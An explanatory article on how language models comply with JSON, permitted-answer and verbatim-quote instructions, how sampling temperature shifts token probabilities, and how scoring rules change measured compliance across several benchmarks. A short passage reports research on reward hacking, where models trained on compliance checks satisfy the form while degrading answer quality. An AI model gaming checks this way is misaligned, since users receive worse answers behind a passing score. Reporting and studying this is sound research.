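# How well language models follow instructions on output format and verbatim quotation, and how sampling temperature changes this

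## What are format instructions, verbatim quotes and sampling temperature?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts include a format instruction, which specifies the form of the reply. It may require a particular data format, or allow only the words "true" and "false". A request for a verbatim quote is a similar instruction, which requires the model to copy a passage from a source character for character. Sampling temperature is a numerical setting, separate from the prompt, that controls how random the model's choice of each word is.

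Data extraction often involves all of these at once. Suppose a veterinary researcher wants to know which cats in a large archive had recently vomited. The archive consists of hurried clinic notes like this invented one:

> Owner reports Milo vomitted 2x on tues, eating ok since. No diarrhea.

The prompt asks whether the record mentions recent vomiting and permits only "true" or "false" as the answer. It also asks for the sentence that justifies the answer, copied exactly, and for both items in JSON, a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data. This output obeys every instruction:

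```
{"vomiting": true, "evidence": "Owner reports Milo vomitted 2x on tues, eating ok since."}
```

In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues (2024) gave a task of this kind to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and five people. They used 250 cat records from a university hospital and asked about six clinical signs, including vomiting.

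### Three ways to fail

A model can get Milo's case right and still add a friendly introduction:

```
Here is the answer you asked for: {"vomiting": true, "evidence": "Owner reports Milo vomitted 2x on tues, eating ok since."}
```

A person can skip a few extra words before a model's JSON output, but a program usually can't. JSON writes a record as an object, which is a pair of curly brackets around names and their values. The standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), allows only whitespace before and after the object. A standard JSON reader that finds other text there stops with an error, called a parse failure. The standard also lets readers accept text that departs from it, and some do, so the same output may break one program and work in another. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested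 several models on doctors' notes and found this kind of failure. Some models wrapped their JSON in a code-formatting tag, which the study describes as a very common error, and others added "helpful" text that made the response invalid.

The next output is perfectly readable JSON with a forbidden answer in it:

```
{"vomiting": "NA", "evidence": ""}
```

Catching this requires a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that the output must have. A schema for Milo's case would require two fields, "vomiting", which must be true or false, and "evidence", which must be text. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard for writing such descriptions, calls a document that passes an instance of the schema and one that fails a violation of it. A pair of quotation marks can determine whether an error is a parse failure or a schema violation.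 Without them, NA would be unreadable, because the only bare words JSON recognises are true, false and null. These must be in lower case, so a bare True is unreadable too.

A tidied-up quote is harder to spot:

```
{"vomiting": true, "evidence": "Owner reports Milo vomited twice on Tuesday, eating OK since."}
```

The answer is right and the JSON is valid, but the model has corrected the spelling, written out "2x" and "tues", and capitalised "OK", so the quoted sentence does not appear in the record. Schema validation can't detect this, because under the draft standard it may depend only on the schema and the document under test, and Milo's record is neither. Someone has to compare the quote with the source separately, and should do so after a JSON reader has decoded the output. JSON puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a piece of text, so a faithful quote can look altered until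 the JSON reader removes the backslash.

In practice, models often tidy quotations less than Milo did. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of models against professional codes of ethics, required a judge model to quote the part of an answer that justified its verdict. The judge often kept the words but left out the markdown symbols, such as the asterisks used for bold type. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how strict the comparison is.

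### Compliance and correctness

Compliance means that an output follows the stated instruction on form, whether or not its content is correct. Wulcan and colleagues observed a case where the output complied but its content was incorrect, and another where the content was correct but the output did not comply.

One record stated that a cat "occasionally strains in litter box to defecate, no diarrhea". GPT-4o shortened this to "occasional diarrhea", which reverses the meaning and breaks the instruction to copy the text. Yet its answer on diarrhea was "False", which was correct. Another record mentioned that the "owner found a spit-up phenobarbital pill on the ground". Every run of GPT-4o answered "True" for vomiting. That is a permitted answer, so it complied with the restriction, but all five people had answered "False". (The study took the majority view of the five people as its standard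 of correctness, and a spat-out pill is at least a less debatable case than most.)

A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that the answers are good. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested could produce valid JSON, but the highest rate of correct values was only 83.0% for text sources and 23.7% for audio.

A genuine quote may not support the claim it accompanies. For example, a model could copy "No diarrhea." exactly and present it as evidence that Milo vomited. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes. It scored support separately, and only for claims with at least one quote that had passed the verbatim check. Under the stricter of its two standards, a judge model found support for 79% of such claims from GPT-5 mini and 36% of those from GPT-4.1 mini.

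Although format compliance guarantees little, researchers measure it partly because software reads the output. A researcher with thousands of records will not open each reply, and a program that expects "true" or "false" may crash on "NA" or, worse, silently leave the record out of the count. Wulcan and colleagues corrected malformed JSON by hand, which becomes less practical as the number of records grows.

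People also use the quotes to check the answers. Wulcan and colleagues asked for quotes so that they could trace how each respondent had reached a decision. When GPT-4o and the people disagreed, the researchers attributed this to interpretation if both had cited the same passage, and otherwise assumed that someone had overlooked a relevant passage. An exact quote makes checking quick because a text search finds the line in the record. A search for a paraphrase finds nothing, so the checker has to read the whole record to find out whether the model reworded a real sentence or invented one.

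### How a model writes

These failures are unsurprising once one knows how a model produces text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but other languages can need more tokens per word. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens.

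The model takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real number, so a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until a special token marks the end of the reply. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate a single step with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The softmax converts logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into probabilities of 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that".

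The simplest way to pick is to draw at random according to these probabilities, as if rolling a weighted die. Temperature changes the weights before the roll. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A T below 1 stretches the gaps between the logits, which sharpens the distribution, and a T above 1 shrinks them and flattens it.

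In the Milo example, we assume the model has written the field name "vomiting" and a colon, and that only three tokens can come next. Their invented logits are 4 for true, 2 for false and 1 for "NA". At T = 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so true has a probability of 54.6 / 64.7, or 84.4%. At T = 2 the formula first halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0.5, and at T = 0.5 it first doubles them to 8, 4 and 2.

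| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| false | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| "NA" | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but never their ranking. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so the ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits, divided by T. The logit for "NA" is 3 below the logit for true, so the model is about 400 times as likely to write true as "NA" at T = 0.5, about 20 times at T = 1, and only about four and a half times at T = 2. A reply contains many such draws, which is part of the reason errors accumulate as temperature rises.

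The formula doesn't work at T = 0, because it would divide by zero. As T shrinks towards 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and at a setting of 0 software takes the highest-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding. In principle it is deterministic, so the same model with the same prompt should always write the same text. In practice the output can vary slightly. Wulcan and colleagues found that the true-or-false answers from five runs of GPT-4o at temperature 0 agreed almost perfectly, though not completely.

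Jurafsky and Martin explain that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that for most tasks people prefer the variety that sampling brings, which is a reason to choose a higher temperature. They also warn that sampling can spoil a sentence, because a vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each very improbable but together likely enough to turn up. Truncation sampling reduces this risk by discarding improbable tokens before the draw. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines top-k sampling as keeping the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p.

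### What an instruction does to the probabilities

By default, a format instruction enters this process only as text in the prompt. "Answer only true or false" goes through the same network as Milo's record and affects the output by changing the logits. In the toy example, "NA" might have a logit of 3 without the instruction and 1 with it. At T = 1, that raises the odds of true over "NA" from less than 3 to 1 to about 20 to 1, but the model can still output "NA". The exponential of a number is never zero, so at any temperature above 0 the formula gives every token in the vocabulary some chance. Truncation sampling does remove tokens completely, but it removes improbable ones, and a forbidden token can be quite probable.

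Instructions shift the logits in the right direction because developers train models to follow them. A model trained only to predict text may continue the prompt instead of doing what it asks. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and replied, in English, that the small dog crossed the road. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is further training on a large collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each response and rewards the model when the response passes. Formal constraints suit this method because a program can easily test whether a response is in JSON, contains a required keyword or comes from a fixed list of options. These checks test only the form of the response, not whether the answer is true, so the training can improve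 compliance without improving correctness.

All this gives a model a strong tendency to follow instructions, but it can still break them. The prompt in the cat study was explicit: "Always provide an answer. Answers can be only TRUE or FALSE." GPT-4o still answered "NA" a handful of times, including once at temperature 0, where chance is supposed to play no part. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it will select a forbidden token if that token has the highest score. To rule out such a token, the software around the model has to block it before the selection is made, which has drawbacks of its own.

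## How is compliance measured, and how much does the scoring rule matter?

A compliance rate is the share of outputs, or of items within outputs, that pass a stated check. Researchers give similar names to checks that differ greatly in strictness, so two published rates are comparable only if their checks match.

### From readable JSON to permitted answers

The weakest check on a JSON output is whether a standard reader can parse it. A stricter check is whether the parsed object satisfies the schema. The output `{"vomiting": true}` parses but fails the schema for Milo's record because the evidence field is missing. An even stricter check is whether each answer comes from the permitted list. Schema validation covers this if the schema contains the list. But many schemas require only that a field hold text, so "NA" or "probably" passes validation and a separate check has to catch it.

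Fewer outputs pass as the checks get stricter. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters to extract events, hazards and supporting quotes from 300 US aviation accident reports. With four fixed worked examples in the prompt, 272 of the 300 outputs parsed, but only 128 met every structural rule. Of the 1,516 quotes in those outputs, 819 (54%) appeared word for word in the report.

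Some structural failures were tiny. The prompt allowed two labels for a link between events, CONTRIBUTES_TO and RESULTS_IN. Across four versions of the prompt, the model wrote RESULT_IN, without the second S, 349 times. A program that searches for RESULTS_IN would miss all of these. The study counted them as errors rather than mapping them to the nearest permitted label.

Parsing can also be strict or lenient. Nanyonga and colleagues' parser first removed the code-formatting marks that models often put around JSON (these marks can hide other errors). If the result still failed to parse, it tried the text between the first opening curly bracket and the last closing one. It would accept the Milo output with the friendly introduction, which a standard parser rejects. The figure of 272 counts outputs from which a program could recover an object, and a strict parser might have accepted fewer.

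### Comparing a quote with its source

Exact matching accepts a quote only if the identical string occurs in the source. Normalised matching first removes specified differences between the two texts, such as capitalisation, extra spaces or markdown symbols, and then looks for an identical string. Fuzzy matching computes how similar the two texts are and accepts any quote whose similarity score is above a threshold.

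Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, used a fuzzy rule to grade quotes from small models that answer questions about supplied passages. Their code compares each quote with the whole passage, using a standard Python function:

similarity = 2M / (length of quote + length of passage)

M is the number of characters in the stretches that the two texts share. A similarity of at least 80% counts as "exact", 50% to 80% as "partial", and anything lower as "inaccurate".

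Milo's record is 69 characters long. The table shows the results of the three kinds of check on the tidied-up quote from earlier and on three other quotes. Both the normalised match and the similarity score ignore capital letters.

| Quote | Exact match | Normalised match | Similarity to the record | Fuzzy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reports Milo vomited twice on Tuesday, eating OK since. | Fail | Fail | 82% | "exact" |
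| Owner reports Milo vomitted 2x on Tues, eating OK since. | Fail | Pass | 90% | "exact" |
| Owner reports Milo vomitted 2x on tues, not eating since. | Fail | Fail | 84% | "exact" |
| No diarrhea. | Pass | Pass | 30% | "inaccurate" |

The tidied-up quote fails both string searches but is still labelled "exact". If the comparison is case-sensitive, its similarity falls to 77% and its label changes to "partial". The quote with "not eating" is more worrying, because it scores higher than the harmless tidying even though it turns a cat with a normal appetite into one that has stopped eating. This happens because similarity measures how many characters changed, and changing only a few can change the meaning.

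"No diarrhea." is a perfect copy but gets the worst label, because the formula penalises a quote for every character of the passage that it leaves out. A genuine quote of length q from a passage of length p scores 2q / (q + p), which reaches 80% only when q is at least two-thirds of p. Most useful quotes are much shorter than that. Subramanian and colleagues reported that 494 of their model's 1,274 quotes (38.8%) were accurate, but this isn't an exact-match rate, because the rule passes some altered quotes and rejects some genuine ones. The total doesn't show which error was more common.

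*TenetBench* is more informative because it breaks down the failures. Its judge model found 1,343 violations of rules that prohibit something, and for each one it quoted a fragment of the answer as evidence. The researchers had decided in advance that a fragment would pass only if it appeared verbatim in the answer, and that at least 95% should pass, but only 62.3% did.

| What happened to the fragment | Number | Share of 1,343 |
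|---|---|---|
| Occurs verbatim in the answer | 837 | 62.3% |
| Occurs once markdown symbols are ignored | 288 | 21.4% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
| Does not occur in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

Under the most generous rule, which ignores markdown and accepts partial matches, the pass rate rises to 93.7%, just short of the target. In the portion of the data that the researchers released (1,120 fragments), the same two rules gave 62.7% and 95.1%, so whether the judge met the target depended only on the rule.

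The fairest rule is probably to ignore markdown but reject shortened and reordered fragments, which puts compliance between those two figures, at 1,125 of 1,343 (84%). This is because asterisks rarely carry meaning, while shortening a quote can remove the word "no". The best rule also depends on what the quotes are for. Software that highlights evidence by searching for the string will miss any fragment without an exact match, including the 288 with missing asterisks. Someone worried about invented evidence will care most about the 85 fragments that don't occur at all.

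### Benchmarks of checkable instructions

Developers usually measure general instruction-following with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. IFEval uses only instructions that a short program can verify, because human graders are slow and expensive and a model acting as grader may be wrong. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction. Some require an answer entirely in JSON, a choice from a list of options, or a word-for-word repetition of the request. Others set a word limit or ban commas.

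IFEval reports two scores because a prompt can contain more than one instruction. Suppose a prompt asks for a title, exactly three bullet points and no commas, and the reply contains one comma but otherwise complies. The reply scores two out of three at the instruction level but zero at the prompt level, where a prompt counts only if the model followed every instruction. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level.

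Each score also has a loose version, which works much like a normalised match. The program makes seven altered copies of the reply by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The reply passes if the original or any copy passes. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a reply that exceeds its word limit, because deleting a line shortens it. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement. Loose scoring raised GPT-4's results to 85.4% and 79.3%, so the same replies can be given any of four scores between 77% and 85%.

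Later users of IFEval have added their own scoring rules. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, follows its scoring but gives zero to a reply in the wrong language, even if the reply follows every explicit instruction.

IFEval is now of little use for comparing the best models because their scores are bunched near the top, which researchers call saturation. *ComplexIF* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark, reports that frontier models score nearly perfectly on IFEval. These scores may only show that models can follow IFEval's 25 types of instruction, which developers have had years to train on, not that they can follow any checkable instruction.

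Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, including counting, formatting and copying. One constraint requires the reply to contain twice as many statements as questions. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints but not the general skill. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores probably overstates this overfitting, because the team chose the new constraints partly for their difficulty.

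Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiment suggests that some of the skill transfers to constraints the model was not trained on. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for passing programmatic checks, using IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. However, its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Many models break the constraint for the sake of the recipe, while models trained this way tend to obey it and write a worse recipe.

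IFBench scores compliance but not answer quality, so a bad recipe can still get full marks if it meets the prompt's constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) scored the two separately and found that models trained with rewards for compliance tend to do well on compliance and poorly on quality. The paper also reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and several developers use only IFBench's compliance score to judge how well models follow instructions.

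Newer benchmarks mostly get harder by adding constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) points out that IFEval never combines more than three constraints, and that earlier studies consistently found combinations harder to follow. *LIFT* (2026) describes one successor with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, and introduces its own test with constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of a reply. In *ComplexIF*, which spreads its constraints over a conversation, the best of 14 models met every format constraint on fewer than half of the tasks, and most models did so on fewer than 30%.

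Prompt-level scores like these are low partly because a response must meet every constraint to count as a success. A model can therefore score low on a long list of constraints even if it has a high success rate on each one. For example, if a model meets each constraint 93% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets ten constraints at once only 48% of the time (0.93 to the power of 10).

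### What the rate is a share of

In data extraction, the compliance rate also depends on whether it is measured per field or per record. Suppose a model processes ten cat records and answers six questions about each, and five of the 60 answers are a forbidden "NA". Compliance per field is 55 out of 60, or 92%. Compliance per record is 50% if the five errors fall in five different records, and 90% if they all fall in one.

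Some studies score both the whole output and its parts. In *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?*, Masciari, Orlando and colleagues (2026) compared JSON with other data formats. They gave each output a render score of 1 if it parsed and 0 if it didn't, and a syntax score equal to the percentage of required key-value pairs it contained. They then combined the two in a weighted sum. The sum is convenient for ranking formats, but it doesn't show whether a poor result came from broken outputs or missing fields.

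A model that supplies no quotes can't misquote anything, which is a further problem with rates per quote. When Nanyonga and colleagues gave SmolLM2 no worked examples, 29 of its 300 outputs met every structural rule, but none of the 300 contained a usable quote. This was possible because the schema allowed an empty list of evidence. The researchers reported the rate of accurate quotes as undefined, since 0% would have implied that the model had misquoted. A rate per quote is safer to interpret alongside the number of quotes or the share of answers that included one.

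The choice of rate can even reverse a comparison. Nanyonga and colleagues also tried a prompt with four examples chosen to resemble each report as closely as possible. Compared with the fixed examples, this raised the share of exact quotes from 54% to 59% but lowered the share of fully compliant outputs from 43% to 33%.

Retries also raise the rate. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of passing and the software retries each failure once, 99% of records end up with a compliant output. That 99% describes the whole system, including its extra calls, rather than the model alone. The assumption of independence is often too optimistic, because a record that broke the format once may well break it again, and at temperature 0 a second attempt with the same prompt may reproduce the failure.

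### Repeated runs

Because outputs vary, careful researchers run the same items several times. The average over those runs doesn't show whether a model fails consistently on the same items or occasionally on any of them. Suppose two models each process 100 records five times and both pass 90% of the checks. Model A always passes on 90 records and always fails on the other 10, while Model B has an independent 10% chance of failing on every run of every record.

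| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| Records that pass all five runs | 90 | about 59 |
| Records that pass at least one run | 90 | almost all 100 |

The average alone isn't enough to decide whether to use retries or which model to choose. Retries would fix nearly all of Model B's failures and none of Model A's. A user who needs the same record to work every time would prefer Model A, and could send its 10 difficult records to a person.

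Repeated runs also make results look more certain than they are. Five runs on each of 50 records produce 250 outputs, but they don't carry as much information as single runs on 250 records, because a record that is awkward in one run tends to be awkward in the next. Statisticians call this clustering. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per record and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same record. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With a pass rate of 90%, the approximate 95% margin of error more than doubles between the two extremes:

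| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (runs are independent) | 250 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 83 | ±6.4 points |
| 1 (runs always agree) | 50 | ±8.3 points |

The bottom row is plausible. *TenetBench* ran its judge three times on the same 300 answers at temperature 0, and the verdicts never differed. Those 900 verdicts show that the judge is consistent, but they provide no more information about its accuracy than 300 would. The tested models' free-text answers varied much more. Across three runs under the same conditions, the text was identical on only 3 of 420 tasks. Repeats may therefore add more information about quotes than about true-or-false answers.

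Several quotes from one document form a cluster too. Nanyonga and colleagues accounted for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 300 reports at random with replacement, keeping all the quotes from each report together, and repeated this 10,000 times. For the prompt with matched examples, the exact-quote rate was 59.5%, with a range of 56.1% to 62.7%. Treating the 1,519 quotes as independent would have given a range of about 57.0% to 61.9%, which is too narrow by a quarter.

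### When a format failure counts as a wrong answer

Many evaluations report only accuracy, and they usually count an output that can't be parsed as wrong. Suppose a model is asked for JSON on 100 records, 20 of its outputs don't parse, and 76 of the other 80 are correct. Its accuracy is 76%, which ranks it below a model that always produces valid JSON and is right 80% of the time. Yet 95% of the first model's parseable outputs were correct, and a program that strips out any introduction before the JSON might recover the other 20.

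Leaving out the unreadable outputs and reporting 95% can overstate the model's accuracy. The unreadable outputs may come mainly from long and confusing records, on which the model would also have made more mistakes. It is clearer to report that 20% of outputs were unreadable and 95% of the rest were correct.

How unparseable outputs are scored matters when interpreting the SmolLM2 results, because each one counted as having missed everything. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the number of parseable outputs from 71 to 256. It also raised the model's F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items found, from 3.7% to 30.8%. Much of the F1 gain could therefore have come from better JSON. Not all of it did, because among the items that the program could read, the share that were correct rose from 15% to 51%.

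A format failure can also inflate measured accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues tested models with roughly 1 billion parameters on medical questions whose only permitted answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe". Llama 3.2 1B listed all three in 321 of 500 cases, and a scorer that only looked for the correct word somewhere in the output put its accuracy at about 80%. Pythia 1.4B repeated part of the instructions, including the word "yes", in 276 cases. Its accuracy dropped from 44% to 9% once the researchers removed the repeated text. On a fact-checking test, Llama sometimes gave both verdicts in the same reply, and counting those replies as wrong cut its score from 49% to 23%.

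Larger models are less likely to fail so crudely, but any scorer that searches for an answer inside free text can make the same error. Subramanian and colleagues responded by marking contradictory answers as wrong and, for some tests, by searching only the text after a marker such as "Answer:". Searching only after the marker raised Phi 1.5's accuracy from 16% to 25%, because the model had been inventing extra answer options before choosing one.

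*TenetBench* excludes format failures from its main score and reports the share of invalid or unresolved verdicts alongside it. That share was initially zero for every model, but a later audit found that the judge had given firm verdicts on some truncated answers that it had been instructed to mark "unclear". Applying the instruction correctly raised one model's unresolved share to 9.0%, above the 5% limit the researchers had set.

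## How reliably do models produce valid JSON and permitted answers?

In two 2026 studies of recent models, between about a third and more than 99.9% of outputs satisfied the schema when only the prompt specified the format. Differences between models explain only part of that range. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 1.6% of the time in one study and 15.7% in the other, although both took their questions from the same dataset.

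### A benchmark with high pass rates

*The Structured Output Benchmark* gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and required an answer that fitted the schema. It has 5,000 records with Wikipedia passages, 209 with scanned documents and 115 with recorded meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as transcripts, so the test doesn't depend on vision or hearing. One record asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito had the same nationality. Its schema requires a list of directors with their nationalities, a true-or-false answer and the reasoning as text.

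In the main runs, the schema appeared only in the prompt, and no software forced the models to follow it. Decoding was greedy for models that supported it. An output passed if it parsed as JSON, had an object or a list at the top level, and satisfied the schema.

On the Wikipedia records, GPT-5.4 passed 99.97% of the time, which is one or two failures in 5,000. The median over the 21 models was 97.5%, and only three models fell below 95%. The worst was GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, at 85.8%. Nearly all of its failures were parse failures, which made up 659 of its 5,000 outputs (13.2%). For 19 of the 21 models, fewer than 2% of outputs failed to parse, and six models had no parse failures. The benchmark limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which may have caused some parse failures, because a reply that stops midway lacks its closing brackets.

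A high pass rate on the Wikipedia records didn't guarantee one elsewhere:

| Model | Wikipedia passages | Scanned documents | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.8% | 88.4% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.8% | 74.6% | 53.9% |

The meeting transcripts are about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, which could explain some of the drop. But most models also did worse on the scanned documents, which are shorter than the Wikipedia passages. Harder schemas are a more likely cause there. The benchmark classes a schema as hard if it contains a list of objects or at least three levels of nesting, and 88% of the document schemas are hard, compared with 61% of the Wikipedia ones. Schema difficulty doesn't explain the results for Gemma 4 31B, which did best on the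 documents.

The benchmark uses a strict standard for value accuracy (the share of values that are correct), which helps explain why no model exceeded 83.0% on text. A model gets no credit for writing "United States" where the answer key has "American", or for listing the right items in the wrong order.

Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, a later table from the company behind the benchmark, covers 29 models. The best value accuracy on text has risen only to 84.5%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models don't always comply better: over all three kinds of source, GPT-5.5 passed 97.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 99.3%. Interfaze has an interest in the ranking, since its own model is eighth. Published definitions of the pass rate differ. The benchmark's paper requires an output to satisfy the schema, but Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* defines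 the rate as the share of responses that are parseable JSON.

### Nine models and a stricter schema

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) reports much higher failure rates in tests of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions about Wikipedia passages and company finances. Each question went through three steps, each with its own schema. The model first listed the people, places and organisations in the question and gave each a short identifier, such as manchester_united. It then gathered facts about them, and finally answered the question.

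Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, validated every output. If an output failed, the program sent the error message back to the model, which had up to three more attempts. Verma analysed 3,997 attempts, counting each retry as a separate attempt.

The prompt contained the schema and the instruction "Return ONLY the JSON — no markdown code fences, no prose, no explanation." Code fences are lines of three backticks around a block of code, and they cause a parse failure.

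| Model | Attempts | Failure rate | Most common failure | Share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Returned the schema | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Wrong length | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Invalid identifier | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Invalid identifier | 85.7% |
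| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Wrong length | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Invalid identifier | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Invalid identifier | 88.9% |

The overall failure rate was 28.2%, but this says little about a typical model because Haiku produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku the rate was 9.3%. Verma gave each failure one main label:

| Main label | Failures | Share |
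|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text outside the length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Introduction before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unreadable output | 1 | 0.1% |

Three models failed at similar rates, between 13.6% and 16.0%, but for different reasons. GPT-4o often copied the schema instead of filling it in (29 of its 70 first attempts at the final step). Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much, and GPT-4o mini mostly produced invalid identifiers. Stripping code fences from the output would not have helped any of them.

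Identifiers had to start with a lower-case letter, contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores, and be 3 to 31 characters long. One of the GPT-5.6 models had to create an identifier for an entity whose name was a street address, and wrote 888_7th_avenue. This represents the address faithfully but breaks the rule because it starts with a digit. The model could have written building_888_7th_avenue, but the prompt didn't specify how to adapt a name that didn't fit.

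Failure rates also varied with subject matter. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 1.2% of attempts with Wikipedia questions and 10.9% with financial questions, and nearly all the financial failures involved length. A model's reliability on one kind of document is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on another, even with the same schema.

Retries fixed most failures. Of 973 runs through the three steps, 948 finished, and seven of the nine models finished every run. Haiku finished 142 of 166 runs, but needed an average of 9.36 attempts per finished run, compared with three if every output had passed.

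### What the code fences hid

All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed, and every one began with a code fence, which the prompt had explicitly forbidden. When Verma removed the fences from all 681 fenced outputs, only 327 (48.0%) passed validation. The other 354 also broke a rule of the schema, usually a length limit.

Removing the fence was enough for 37 of the 41 fenced outputs from Sonnet 5, but for only 290 of the 640 from Haiku, the only other model that used fences. The 48.0% figure therefore mostly reflects Haiku's outputs.

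The hidden errors also made retries less effective. A JSON parser stops at a code fence, so the error message reported unreadable JSON and didn't mention the length limit. After that message, 240 of Haiku's 475 second attempts passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt onwards, no attempt had a fence and every failure exceeded the length limit.

Haiku eventually produced a valid output in 451 of the 475 cases. In the other 24, it ran out of attempts with a field that was too long, and that field had already been too long inside the fence in the first attempt. In 23 of these cases, the model received only one message about length before its final attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, so that the message identifies the length problem, but did not test whether this helps. The limit was already in the prompt, so a clearer message might not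 have been enough.

Hidden errors can also make a better prompt look harmful. Verma tried two other prompts with Haiku on the Wikipedia questions. One included a warning that the program would reject any response that started with backticks, and the other included a correct and an incorrect example.

| Prompt | Attempts with a fence | Length errors as the main label | Length errors including hidden ones |
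|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.0% | 14.4% | 37.8% |
| Stern warning | 33.9% | 16.4% | 30.2% |
| Examples | 25.0% | 22.7% | 36.9% |

By the main labels, the examples halved the code fences. The last column shows that they didn't make the model write longer text. The main labels show an increase only because, with fewer fences, they reveal long text that was already there. The comparison can't establish which prompt is best, because the groups were of very different sizes and the questions weren't matched. Even with the sternest warning, a third of attempts had fences.

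### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 can be compared fairly directly. Both tested the model at temperature 0 with the schema only in the prompt, and both used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The model's failure rate was 1.6% on the benchmark's Wikipedia records and 15.7% in Verma's study.

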